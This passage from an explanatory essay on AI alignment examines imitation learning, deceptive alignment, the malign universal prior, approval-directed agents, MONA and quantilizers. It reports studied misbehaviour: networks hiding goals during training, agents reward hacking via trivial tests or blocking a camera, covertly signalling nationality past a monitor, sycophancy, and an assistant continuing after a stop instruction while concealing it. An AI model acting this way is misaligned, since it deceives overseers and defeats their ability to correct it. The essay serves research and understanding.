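Cohen and Hutter object to the fourth premise because predicting the clerk's next word is a very short-term goal, and conquering the world first would take too long to help. Most of their reply concerns the fifth premise. Suppose a subagent decides whether the network should look at the customer's order history or at the tone of her complaint. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do. In one model, N, a choice affects only the computation that leads to the prediction. In another, M, it also affects a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything the subagent has observed, but N is simpler, so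 the subagent has no reason to adopt M.

One objection is that an imitator already needs to know a great deal about Earth, including that it contains computers, so M should add almost no complexity. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner needs to know what would happen if its own choice were different, which is different from knowing what a computer does. Connecting a planner's choices to a model of the world always adds complexity.

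The dispute depends on whether the goal extends beyond the current prediction. The reply is convincing for behavior cloning from a fixed archive, where the network's outputs don't affect later examples. With a method like DAgger, the copy's actions lead to the situations it learns from next, so the training data would contain evidence for M. Even then, a subagent would have a reason to use that evidence only if its goal included future predictions as well as the current one. It might then, for example, steer customers toward questions whose answers are easy to predict.

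### Hypotheses with someone inside them

Christiano's argument dates from a 2016 essay and is much stranger. It concerns an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Theorists call this weighting the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the central idea, which goes roughly like this:

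1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. Some of those beings would realize that predictors elsewhere might be running their universe as a hypothesis.
3. They could arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions, so that the predictor came to trust it.
4. At an important moment they could output a false prediction that served their own interests.
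5. Programs like this are short enough to have a real influence on the predictor.

An imitator of this kind would copy the clerk perfectly until one day it sent a message the beings had chosen. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

They dispute the last premise. To match the clerk's emails, the beings would have to pick the clerk out of all the things they might imitate. A program could follow whatever procedure they used to pick, without first simulating a universe and its inhabitants. That program would be shorter, so it would get more weight.

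Cohen also doubted that the beings could control their universe's output. In the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Cohen imagined beings who understand the physics of their universe perfectly but can't see the 80 instructions that determine what it outputs. If each instruction has three possible forms, there are 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸, and nothing the beings observe favors any of them. Christiano answered that the beings wouldn't need to guess the right combination. They could send their message in many ways at once, and a signal designed to be found should need a shorter description than the readings of an arbitrary camera on Earth.

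The disagreement has narrowed a little. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, previously a skeptic, concedes that the idealized predictor doesn't start from the assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it has to use bits to specify that its data come from an inhabited planet. The beings can skip much of this specification because they are interested only in places where someone makes decisions. But Wyeth also lists many conditions the beings would have to meet, including having enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and guesses that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* raises the more basic problem that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so strictly speaking the beings could neither use it nor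 simulate anyone who did.

Real neural networks don't search through all possible universes, and they don't have enough compute to simulate even one in detail. The argument is more relevant to theoretical designs such as the pessimistic imitator, whose guarantees weaken when its list of models is too broad.

### Imitating well until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues describe the possibility that has had the most influence on the field, which they call deceptive alignment. Applied to an imitator, the argument runs:

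1. Training may produce a network that searches for outputs that serve a goal of its own.
2. The goal may concern the future, beyond the next time training adjusts the network.
3. The network may represent the fact that training selects it for good imitation and would change it if it imitated badly.
4. It may expect this threat of change to end.
5. It would then imitate people well during training, keep its goal unchanged, and pursue the goal afterward.

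The paper illustrates this with a robot that designers train to go to corner A of a grid, but whose own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five trips, and training can change it after each of the first two but not after that. If it goes to B on the first trip, training corrects it and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the other three. An observer who saw only those first two trips couldn't tell it from a robot that had learned the right goal.

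Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper argues only that this could happen, and that its examples come from reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner may need to plan far ahead to do well, which would encourage the kind of goal in the second premise. An imitator, by contrast, is scored on one prediction at a time. Hubinger has said the argument covers every kind of machine learning, but the paper gives no example of an imitator that behaves this way.

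They first argue against the second and third premises. Training would preserve a subagent only because it helped with prediction. To help, the subagent would never need to think of itself as part of a world that continues after the next adjustment, or even have a concept of itself. Current planning programs compare the results of different actions without any such concept.

Hubinger and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that a network can learn facts about its own training from the data, as a system that forecasts technology stocks might from news about AI. Language models are now trained on a great deal of text about how developers train language models, so they can easily pick up this knowledge. But a model can use it to continue an article about AI without applying it to its own situation, and the argument requires a model that does apply it to itself and also has a long-term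 goal.

### Would a hidden goal survive?

Cohen and Hutter's second counterargument concerns the fifth premise, that good imitation would protect the goal. To imitate people well, a deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to let the subimitator's answer through, which they argue takes no intelligence.

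A simplified version in symbols makes the disagreement clearer. Let π_H be the subimitator's prediction of the clerk, π_D the output that would serve the hidden goal, and g the share of control that the subagent gives to the subimitator:

π(a | s) = g(s) × π_H(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) × π_D(a | s).

If g is below 1 in some training situation and π_H predicts the clerk better than π_D does, training raises g. Once g is 1 in every training situation, neither π_D nor the goal behind it affects the penalty.

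The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this point. Hubinger and colleagues infer that the goal "crystallizes", meaning that almost nothing would push it to change apart from random drift and any general preference for simpler or faster networks. Cohen and Hutter infer that training would not preserve the goal, because a part that always answers yes could do the subagent's job with fewer parameters. In their view, training would then use the spare parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions to the usual reply. They add that this pressure would continue even after a goal had crystallized.

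How fast an unused goal would disappear depends on the training method. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and rely on the training examples to restore the useful ones. If each step removes 0.003%, a parameter that nothing restores shrinks to about 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps, so a subagent made of such parameters wouldn't last long.

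But some of its parameters might be useful. The planner that serves a hidden goal could also be the one that predicts when the clerk would ship the teapot, in which case training would maintain it. Cohen and Hutter respond with the example of a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist behind a song. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gradually loses its ability to identify artists, even though both skills use the same parameters. Similarly, the planner would survive while the parts that determine when to stop imitating would decay. This seems right if those parts are large or easily disrupted. If they are only a small change to the planner, they might decay slowly, and nobody knows how small the change would need to be.

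Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a deceptive network might protect itself by becoming so fragile that any change to its goal would worsen its performance, so training would not change it. Cohen and Hutter find this implausible for an imitator because each adjustment to a network changes a vast number of parameters, and a subagent that can only approve the subimitator's answer or interfere with it has almost no control over those parameters. Interfering would worsen the imitation and so cause the changes the subagent was trying to avoid.

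They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how designers build the network. It also fits a separate subagent better than the mesa-optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, since if the whole network is one planner, there may be no separate approval step for training to replace. Such a network would have to work out repeatedly that imitating the clerk serves its goal, while a plain imitator would produce the clerk's reply directly. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this extra work, but think it could be small on difficult tasks. They also note that training adjusts a network in small steps, so it might get stuck with a deceptive planner even if a plain imitator would do better.

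### Planning in models that only predict

These arguments assume that a network trained to predict contains planning, which experiments can test. Researchers often look for planning with a probe, a small program used to predict upcoming words from the network's internal activity. But a probe's success isn't enough to show that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting takes no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that drives its output. To show that information drives the output, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the text changes.

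Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, applied this stricter test to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They compared the base model with a version further trained to follow instructions. A version counts as planning if it represents a later word before writing it, and suppressing that representation changes the words in between and removes the later word.

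In one programming task, the instruction-following version had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. The code refers to that item with a "1", which the model represented eight tokens before writing it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. The base model also planned, but less effectively, so it reliably solved tasks that needed only improvisation and did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the further training refined an ability that training on prediction had already produced.

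Learning to predict can also encourage longer plans when the data require them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models to predict sequences from an artificial grammar and paths through a network of points. The models' computation before the first output shared information mainly with the next few tokens in the grammar task, but with tokens much further ahead in the path task. This doesn't show that the models used all of that information to plan.

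These results support the claim that prediction can produce planning, as Krueger and Yudkowsky expected. They offer much less support for a subagent. The plans that Nainani and colleagues found are for finishing a piece of text, and the goal of writing "1" has no further role once the "1" is written. To motivate deceptive alignment, a goal would have to persist through changes of subject and through training. The tests did not measure whether any goal persists in this way.

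### Planning in models with further training

The best-known example of planning comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which, like other leading chatbots, is not a pure imitator. Nainani and colleagues describe how other researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before starting the second line, Haiku already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Given the same first line, the instruction-following version of Gemma also ended with "habit", but it chose the word only when it reached the end of the line.

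Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, all trained further to follow instructions. They looked for evidence that a model represents a later word and also chooses earlier words to fit it. For example, to describe someone who handles financial records as "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" rather than "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got "an" right more than 80% of the time. It chose "an" less reliably when the researchers switched off its representation of the planned word. When they strengthened the corresponding representations in models that had failed, those models improved.

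The plans were still short. The larger Qwen models rhymed correctly in more than half of their couplets but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to the rhyme. Since planning improved with size, much larger models may well plan further ahead.

Some of that planning may come from training for results rather than from imitation. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites Li and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how models represent the text they are about to write and makes that text more structured. It also cites evidence of planning in networks that play chess and solve block-moving puzzles. Such networks are usually trained to succeed at their task, so they are weak evidence of what a network would learn from a clerk's old emails.

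## Can an AI follow human approval instead of copying human acts?

An AI that imitates the shop's clerk uses whatever planning ability it has to predict what the clerk would write. If it could write a better reply than the clerk's, such as one that calmed an angry customer in two sentences, its training would give it no reason to send that reply. An approval-directed agent would send the better reply if it predicted that its overseer, the shop's manager, would rate that reply highest on reflection.

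### Rating the act

Let V(s, a) be the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give action a in situation s after considering it at length. In each situation, the agent chooses by expected rating:

a = the action with the highest E[V(s, a)].

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagined building an approval-directed agent on a system that can put a probability on any English sentence. The agent would use that system to estimate how highly the overseer would rate an action after having a few hours to decide.

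An outcome-directed agent instead scores what happens after the action, U(outcome), and takes the action with the highest expected score. In chess, it makes the moves most likely to win, including moves that look like blunders to everyone watching. An approval-directed player makes the moves its overseer would consider good. Because a move has to look good to both the player and the overseer, the player performs only as well as the weaker of the two.

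Christiano gave reasons to think this limit is less severe than it seems. The imagined overseer can spend hours on a decision that the agent has to make in a second. The overseer can also rate small decisions inside the agent, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and many good small decisions could add up to better chess than the overseer plays. AI assistants could also make the overseer more capable.

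The overseer has to rate actions carefully. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggested that ratings should reflect how much is at stake. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0 and the detour gets 0.995, the agent takes the detour. Alternatively, the overseer can mark down any crossing that the agent didn't know to be safe.

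### An instruction to stop

The two kinds of agent can behave alike for months. Then one evening the manager suspects a software fault and tells the shop's assistant to send nothing until morning. Forty customers are waiting, and the assistant is 95% sure it is working properly.

Suppose an outcome-directed assistant gains a point for each customer it helps and loses one for each it misleads. Carrying on is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 40 = 36 points, and stopping is worth nothing, so it carries on and has a reason to keep the manager from finding out. An approval-directed assistant predicts how the manager would rate each option if the manager knew about the queue and the 95%. If it expects a rating of 0.9 for stopping and 0.2 for carrying on, it stops. But if one of the forty customers is about to plug in a heater the shop has recalled, the manager might give 0.95 to sending a single warning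 and then stopping, and the assistant would do that.

The designer of the outcome-directed assistant could penalize disobedience, but would have to think of it beforehand and choose the right penalty. Christiano's follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, considers a similar case and concludes that deference takes almost no extra design work. An agent that follows approval has no motive to resist correction unless the overseer would, on reflection, approve of resisting.

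### Why mistakes might stay small

Under this proposal, the designers also don't have to write down a goal. Judging a whole future by how much people would like it on reflection would require knowing more than humanity knows now and having settled what kind of society we want. Judging one action requires much less. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows, not find out where it actually is.

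Christiano also expected errors to do less damage. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, and someone soon notices. By contrast, a planner with a slightly wrong goal would have a motive to hide the flaw. An approval-directed agent can also help replace its own reasoning methods or its overseer if the current overseer approves, so early design choices need not be permanent. This flexibility is also a risk, because an impostor who persuades the overseer just once could take over the role.

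These arguments about what the design rewards assume that the overseer's ratings of the actions the agent considers are roughly right. The most serious objection is that the agent's search can make this assumption false.

### Searching for acts that fool the rater

Suppose one in every 10,000 replies would mislead the manager into a rating of 0.99, while the best honest reply would get 0.95. An assistant that compares ten replies chosen at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding a misleading one. If it compares 100,000, the chance is above 99.99%, and it sends the misleading reply because it has the highest rating. The manager's judgment is equally good in both cases, so the added risk comes from searching through more replies.

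The problem is mild when the AI has only a few actions to choose from, but much harder to dismiss when an action can be three paragraphs of English, which leaves room for flattery, false evidence and skilled persuasion. Using predicted ratings doesn't remove the problem, because a good predictor will give a high score to a reply that would have fooled the manager, even if the manager never sees it.

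Christiano's answer was to apply approval to the agent's thinking as well. The manager wouldn't approve of an assistant looking for emails that trick managers, so an assistant that chose its thoughts by approval wouldn't look for them. But the manager's ratings of thoughts will contain errors too, so this may only move the problem from actions to thoughts. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that when people provide the ratings, training will favor actions that distort a person's judgment merely by being seen, and that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw. It argues that this incentive affects only what the agent shows a rater, because an action's effects on the rater after the agent carries it out don't raise its rating.

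Later critics thought this arrangement unwise because it sets a powerful search against the judge meant to control it. They preferred an assistant that cares about helping customers to one that cares about the manager's opinion of its help. Defenders replied that an assistant's own values might be slightly wrong, and that a capable planner would push those to extremes too. They added that a judge who can examine the assistant's plans might learn to spot tricks. Both sides came to see both designs as difficult but still disagreed about which was worse.

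### Judging an act one doesn't understand

An overseer can also misjudge an action without anyone trying to mislead them. To rate an action well, the overseer needs to know everything relevant that the agent knows. If the assistant has noticed a pattern in ten thousand old orders and the manager hasn't, the manager can't tell a clever discount from a foolish one. Christiano proposed that the agent explain its reasoning, and that the overseer approve only changes to the agent that keep its thinking comprehensible. He left open whether people could learn enough in the time available, which might be a week for an important decision.

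Giving the overseer more time to think would help only up to a point. Someone who thought about a question for a thousand years might come to care about different things, or decide that the world was a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred to ask what the overseer would say after thinking for a few hours in ordinary conditions.

Approval also has a practical drawback. A shop that trains its assistant on outcomes can send an email, wait for the customer's reply, and then judge the email. An overseer who rates the email when the assistant proposes it has to predict the reply. This is a serious handicap for agents meant to find strategies that no person would have thought of.

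### Can approval become a goal?

The agent has to predict ratings, and it may need to plan to predict them well. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without creating goals inside it. He at first doubted that a blind search over possible programs could produce one, partly because of the risk of goal misgeneralization. He later came to think that this kind of training could probably work.

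A mathematical point sharpens the worry. Let M(s, a) be any rule for rating acts. There is always a reward for which a far-sighted planner would make exactly the same choices:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the weight the planner gives to later rewards. So training an agent on one act at a time doesn't ensure that it thinks only one act ahead. If the manager rates each email by the sales it will eventually bring, an assistant has to reason about eventual sales to predict the rating. It may then find that collecting customers' private data earns approval for the same reason that it would earn profit.

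The usual reply is that people don't rate acts only by adding up consequences. A manager who saw the assistant buying stolen data would rate that act poorly, however good the sales forecast. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that learned to steer a racing boat in circles, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each steering move would have objected almost immediately. But a person in charge of the reward could also have noticed the circling and changed the reward, so part of the benefit comes from having someone watch. Approval helps most if errors in rating single acts rarely add up to a harmful plan, and that depends on what raters do in practice.

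### Training on the ratings people give

The nearest thing to approval-direction in wide use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that developers have used to turn base models into helpful chatbots. People read two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that accounts for their choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

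If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the predicted chance that people will prefer A is about 73%. With a three-point lead, it is about 95%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

As in Christiano's proposal, people judge the reply itself before it has any effect on the world. But they spend minutes on it rather than hours, and they may be tired, hurried or wrong. The reward model combines the opinions of many people who disagree. Training then tests an enormous number of replies against that model, which is the kind of search that worries critics of approval-direction.

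The best-documented result is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five of the AI assistants they tested. When a user questioned a correct answer, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on questions in which the user held a common misconception, and it scored a reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with a good explanation, the truthful reply usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering one still did about 45% of the time. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were not the only cause; people flatter each other in writing,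 and a model that imitates their writing learns to do the same.

Training on human approval can produce convincing wrong answers, which are harder to recognize than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human feedback for reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then asked people to judge the answers in a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in the programming task. Nobody had asked the models to mislead, but persuasive wrong answers scored well, so training produced more of them.

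### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and endorsed users' anger. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. A few expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

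The episode gives some support to Christiano's view that mistakes about approval are visible and correctable, since the public noticed this one almost at once. It also shows that a user's click can differ greatly from what they would approve of on reflection. Many people who enjoyed a flattering reply would presumably have rated it lower after a few hours' thought, especially if they had acted on it by then.

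People may not naturally reflect before they approve of something, though. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a model on these ratings would reward the sycophancy that caused the harm.

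### Approval for each step instead of reward for results

All of these failures involve a single reply that pleases its rater. An agent that takes many steps can also use an early step to make a later one score well, which is harder to detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. MONA trains each step only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

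In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received the same feedback but wrote a program that sorted the list. It had a lower measured score than the other agent, but did better on thorough tests that neither had seen.

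In the second experiment, the agent summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The agent gained a point for each decision that matched the rewarded one and lost a point for each that didn't, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by learning to describe the same finances favorably for Welsh applicants and doubtfully for English ones, and it hardly ever alerted a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

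The overseer must judge whether a step looks useful without seeing how it turns out. When the team based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from the summary, the agent learned to convey nationality again through the summary's tone. An overseer who rates steps after seeing their results can therefore bring back the problem that approval was meant to solve.

### What MONA gives up

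MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well the clerk would do if the clerk took over immediately afterward. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent that always takes the action with the highest total of rating and immediate reward earns at least as much as the clerk in every situation, while perfect imitation can only equal the clerk. The theorem assumes the ratings are accurate, and the gain is in measured reward, which may not be what the shop wants.

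The agent also misses good strategies that no overseer would have recognized. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later thought brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it, since nobody would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for present systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

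MONA also doesn't stop an agent from fooling the overseer within one step. The programming agent could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, and Farquhar and colleagues state that the method cannot cure sycophancy. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For the shop, that might mean approving one email at a time, but a single email can still contain a false promise about a toaster refund.

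The third experiment used a simple grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. The approval came from a policy already known to behave correctly, which is a better overseer than any real task will have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the main result from the original team's released data, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples.

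| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never cheated, but it usually failed to do anything useful. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so its low success rate may mostly reflect too little training. The 0% cheating rate is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push one box into the hole has had little chance to discover that it could block the camera and push in two.

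## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

If an approval-directed assistant compares enough replies, it will probably find and send one that misleads the manager. A quantilizer limits this danger by picking at random among the better replies a person might send. A misleading reply that people hardly ever write therefore stays fairly rare, even if it scores highest.

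### The definition, applied to a broken toaster

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and U(a) its expected proxy reward. A quantilizer ranks the actions by U and works down from the top until it has covered a fraction q of the base distribution. Each action in that top part gets the probability

Q(a) = D(a) / q,

and each action below it gets zero. If the cutoff falls partway through an action, that action gets whatever probability remains.

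In the earlier example, a customer wants a refund on a toaster that is out of warranty. The machine predicts how likely the clerk is to send each of four replies and how many stars each reply would get.

| Reply | Expected stars | Clerk (q = 1) | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely promise a refund | 4.8 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Offer a discount on a new toaster | 4.1 | 9% | 45% | 90% | 0% |
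| Refuse and suggest a repair shop | 3.2 | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Simply refuse | 2.0 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average stars | | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Average after hidden cost | | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | −3.2 |

At q = 1 the machine imitates the clerk. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that chooses only among things the clerk might do. The last row subtracts eight stars for each false promise, to represent harm that the ratings miss. By that measure q = 0.1 is best, but the shop can't calculate this row because it doesn't know how much harm a false promise does. If it did, it could include that harm in the score.

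### Why rare disasters stay fairly rare

The guarantee follows from the definition, because no action's probability rises above D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be zero but not negative, and let k be its average under the base distribution. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) × c(a) = k / q.

If the clerk would cause some disaster once in a million emails, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it with probability at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000, per email. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is, and even if the disastrous email has the highest proxy reward, in which case a maximizer would send it every time.

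Whether one in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how often the machine acts. A shop that answers 10,000 emails a day would expect such a disaster about once every hundred days from the clerk and up to once a day from the quantilizer.

### The best that anyone can do without knowing the cost

Taylor also proved an optimality theorem. Suppose the designers insist that no possible hidden cost may average more than 1/q times its level under the base distribution. According to MIRI, no strategy that meets this condition has a higher expected proxy reward than quantilization.

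The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the hidden cost. If a strategy gives any action a probability above D(a)/q, the adversary can put the whole cost on that action and exceed the limit. So each action's probability can be at most D(a)/q. A quantilizer earns the most reward under this constraint by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1.

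This also explains why the machine has to choose at random. The clerk may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a particular three-paragraph email. A rule that always sends the top-scoring reply could make that email a billion times as likely, even if the score includes a penalty for unusual replies, and the email's expected hidden harm may grow by the same factor. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that any such rule can have unlimited losses when the possible actions form a continuum.

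The theorem assumes that the hidden part of the reward can only lower the total, and that the designers know nothing about it except that its average under the base distribution is tolerable. Designers who know more can do better. The theorem also covers a single decision and takes the base distribution as given.

### Where does the trusted distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected each apple. The essay also asks where trusted distributions come from, and how to estimate the average error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until, possibly quite suddenly, it fails. In the toaster example, the average after hidden cost peaks at q = 0.1, and by q = 0.01 every reply is a lie.

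The highest-ranked replies can be much worse than the rest of the base distribution. If the only replies that get nearly five stars are false promises, a quantilizer with a small q selects mostly false promises. The bound still holds, but it is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, which was already too high.

In practice the base distribution would be a learned copy of the clerk, and selection makes the copy's errors matter more. Suppose the clerk would send a disastrous email once in a million times, but the copy would send one once in a thousand. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer could then send one as often as one time in ten. A very predictable clerk is a problem even if the copy is perfect. When the clerk would almost certainly send one particular reply, the quantilizer has little else to choose from. If the copy is imperfect, any variety in the candidates may come mainly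 from its mistakes.

A quantilizer might also build another AI. *Embedded Agency* notes that it has no special reason to make the new system a quantilizer too. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be very unlikely under the base distribution. This is more reassuring for a quantilizer that imitates a clerk answering email than for one that imitates a software engineer, since engineers quite often write programs that maximize a score.

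### Hidden benefits

The bound on hidden cost leaves out any good people do that the score misses. Suppose 1% of the clerk's replies include a warning about a recalled heater. Each warning prevents harm worth 1,000 points but gets few stars, because it annoys customers who wrote about something else. Hidden harms in the other replies average 10 points per email, which cancels the benefit of the warnings. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could drop every warning and double the other harms, for a net loss of 20 points per email, compared with zero for the clerk.

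Carey worked out what each strategy can guarantee in such cases. Total performance is the proxy reward U plus a hidden reward I, which may be positive or negative. E_Q and E_D denote averages under the quantilizer and the base distribution. The demonstrations are adequate if E_D[I] is at least −k.

| Hidden reward | Best guaranteed performance | Strategy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q | Quantilizer |
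| Never below −c | The larger of max U − c and E_D[U] − k | Maximizer or imitator |
| No limit either way | E_D[U] − k | Imitator |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's original result. In the heater example, c is 1,000, so at q = 0.5 the guarantee allows a loss of 1,000 points, far more than the actual 20. In the second row, losses are limited, so the designers might as well maximize if the limit is low enough and imitate otherwise. When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, any departure from the base distribution could be arbitrarily bad, so only plain imitation has a guarantee.

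The last row may be the most realistic for an AI with wide powers, because ordinary actions can have large effects that nobody foresees. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The first row fits a narrow task better, as long as the designers have included nearly everything good about the task in the score.

### Whole plans and single steps

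A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can multiply the risk at every step, so over T steps a particular sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose a customer would hand over her bank details only after five replies that each push her slightly further, and the clerk would send that sequence by chance once in a million conversations. With q = 0.1 at each step, the quantilizer would send it with probability at most 10⁵ times one in a million, or one in ten. If the quantilizer instead chose once among whole conversations, with the same q, the probability would be at most one in 100,000.

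The multiplication matters only when harm depends on a combination of steps. If each reply does its own damage and the total is the sum, quantilizing replies separately raises the expected damage by at most a factor of 1/q. But the designers would have to know in advance that the damage adds up this way, and quantilizing was meant to avoid assumptions about the hidden cost.

Quantilizing whole plans is safer than quantilizing each step, but it gives up a lot of performance. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one a person makes an excellent choice 10% of the time. People then average one excellent choice per attempt. A machine that picks from the top 10% of choices at every step makes ten excellent choices, but it can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is among people. A machine that picks from the top 1% of whole attempts averages only about four, because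 attempts with more are rare. To find a plan that appears once in a trillion human attempts, q would have to be about one in a trillion, which would make the bound too weak to be useful for almost any risk.

Some tasks avoid the problem because they need only one important choice. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent whose reward readings are wrong in a few situations. The agent visits every situation, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. The paper proves a limit on the agent's average loss if it can stay in any situation it picks. The method works well when truly good situations greatly outnumber corrupted ones, but visiting every situation first would be reckless if some mistakes were permanent.

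### An early test on three games

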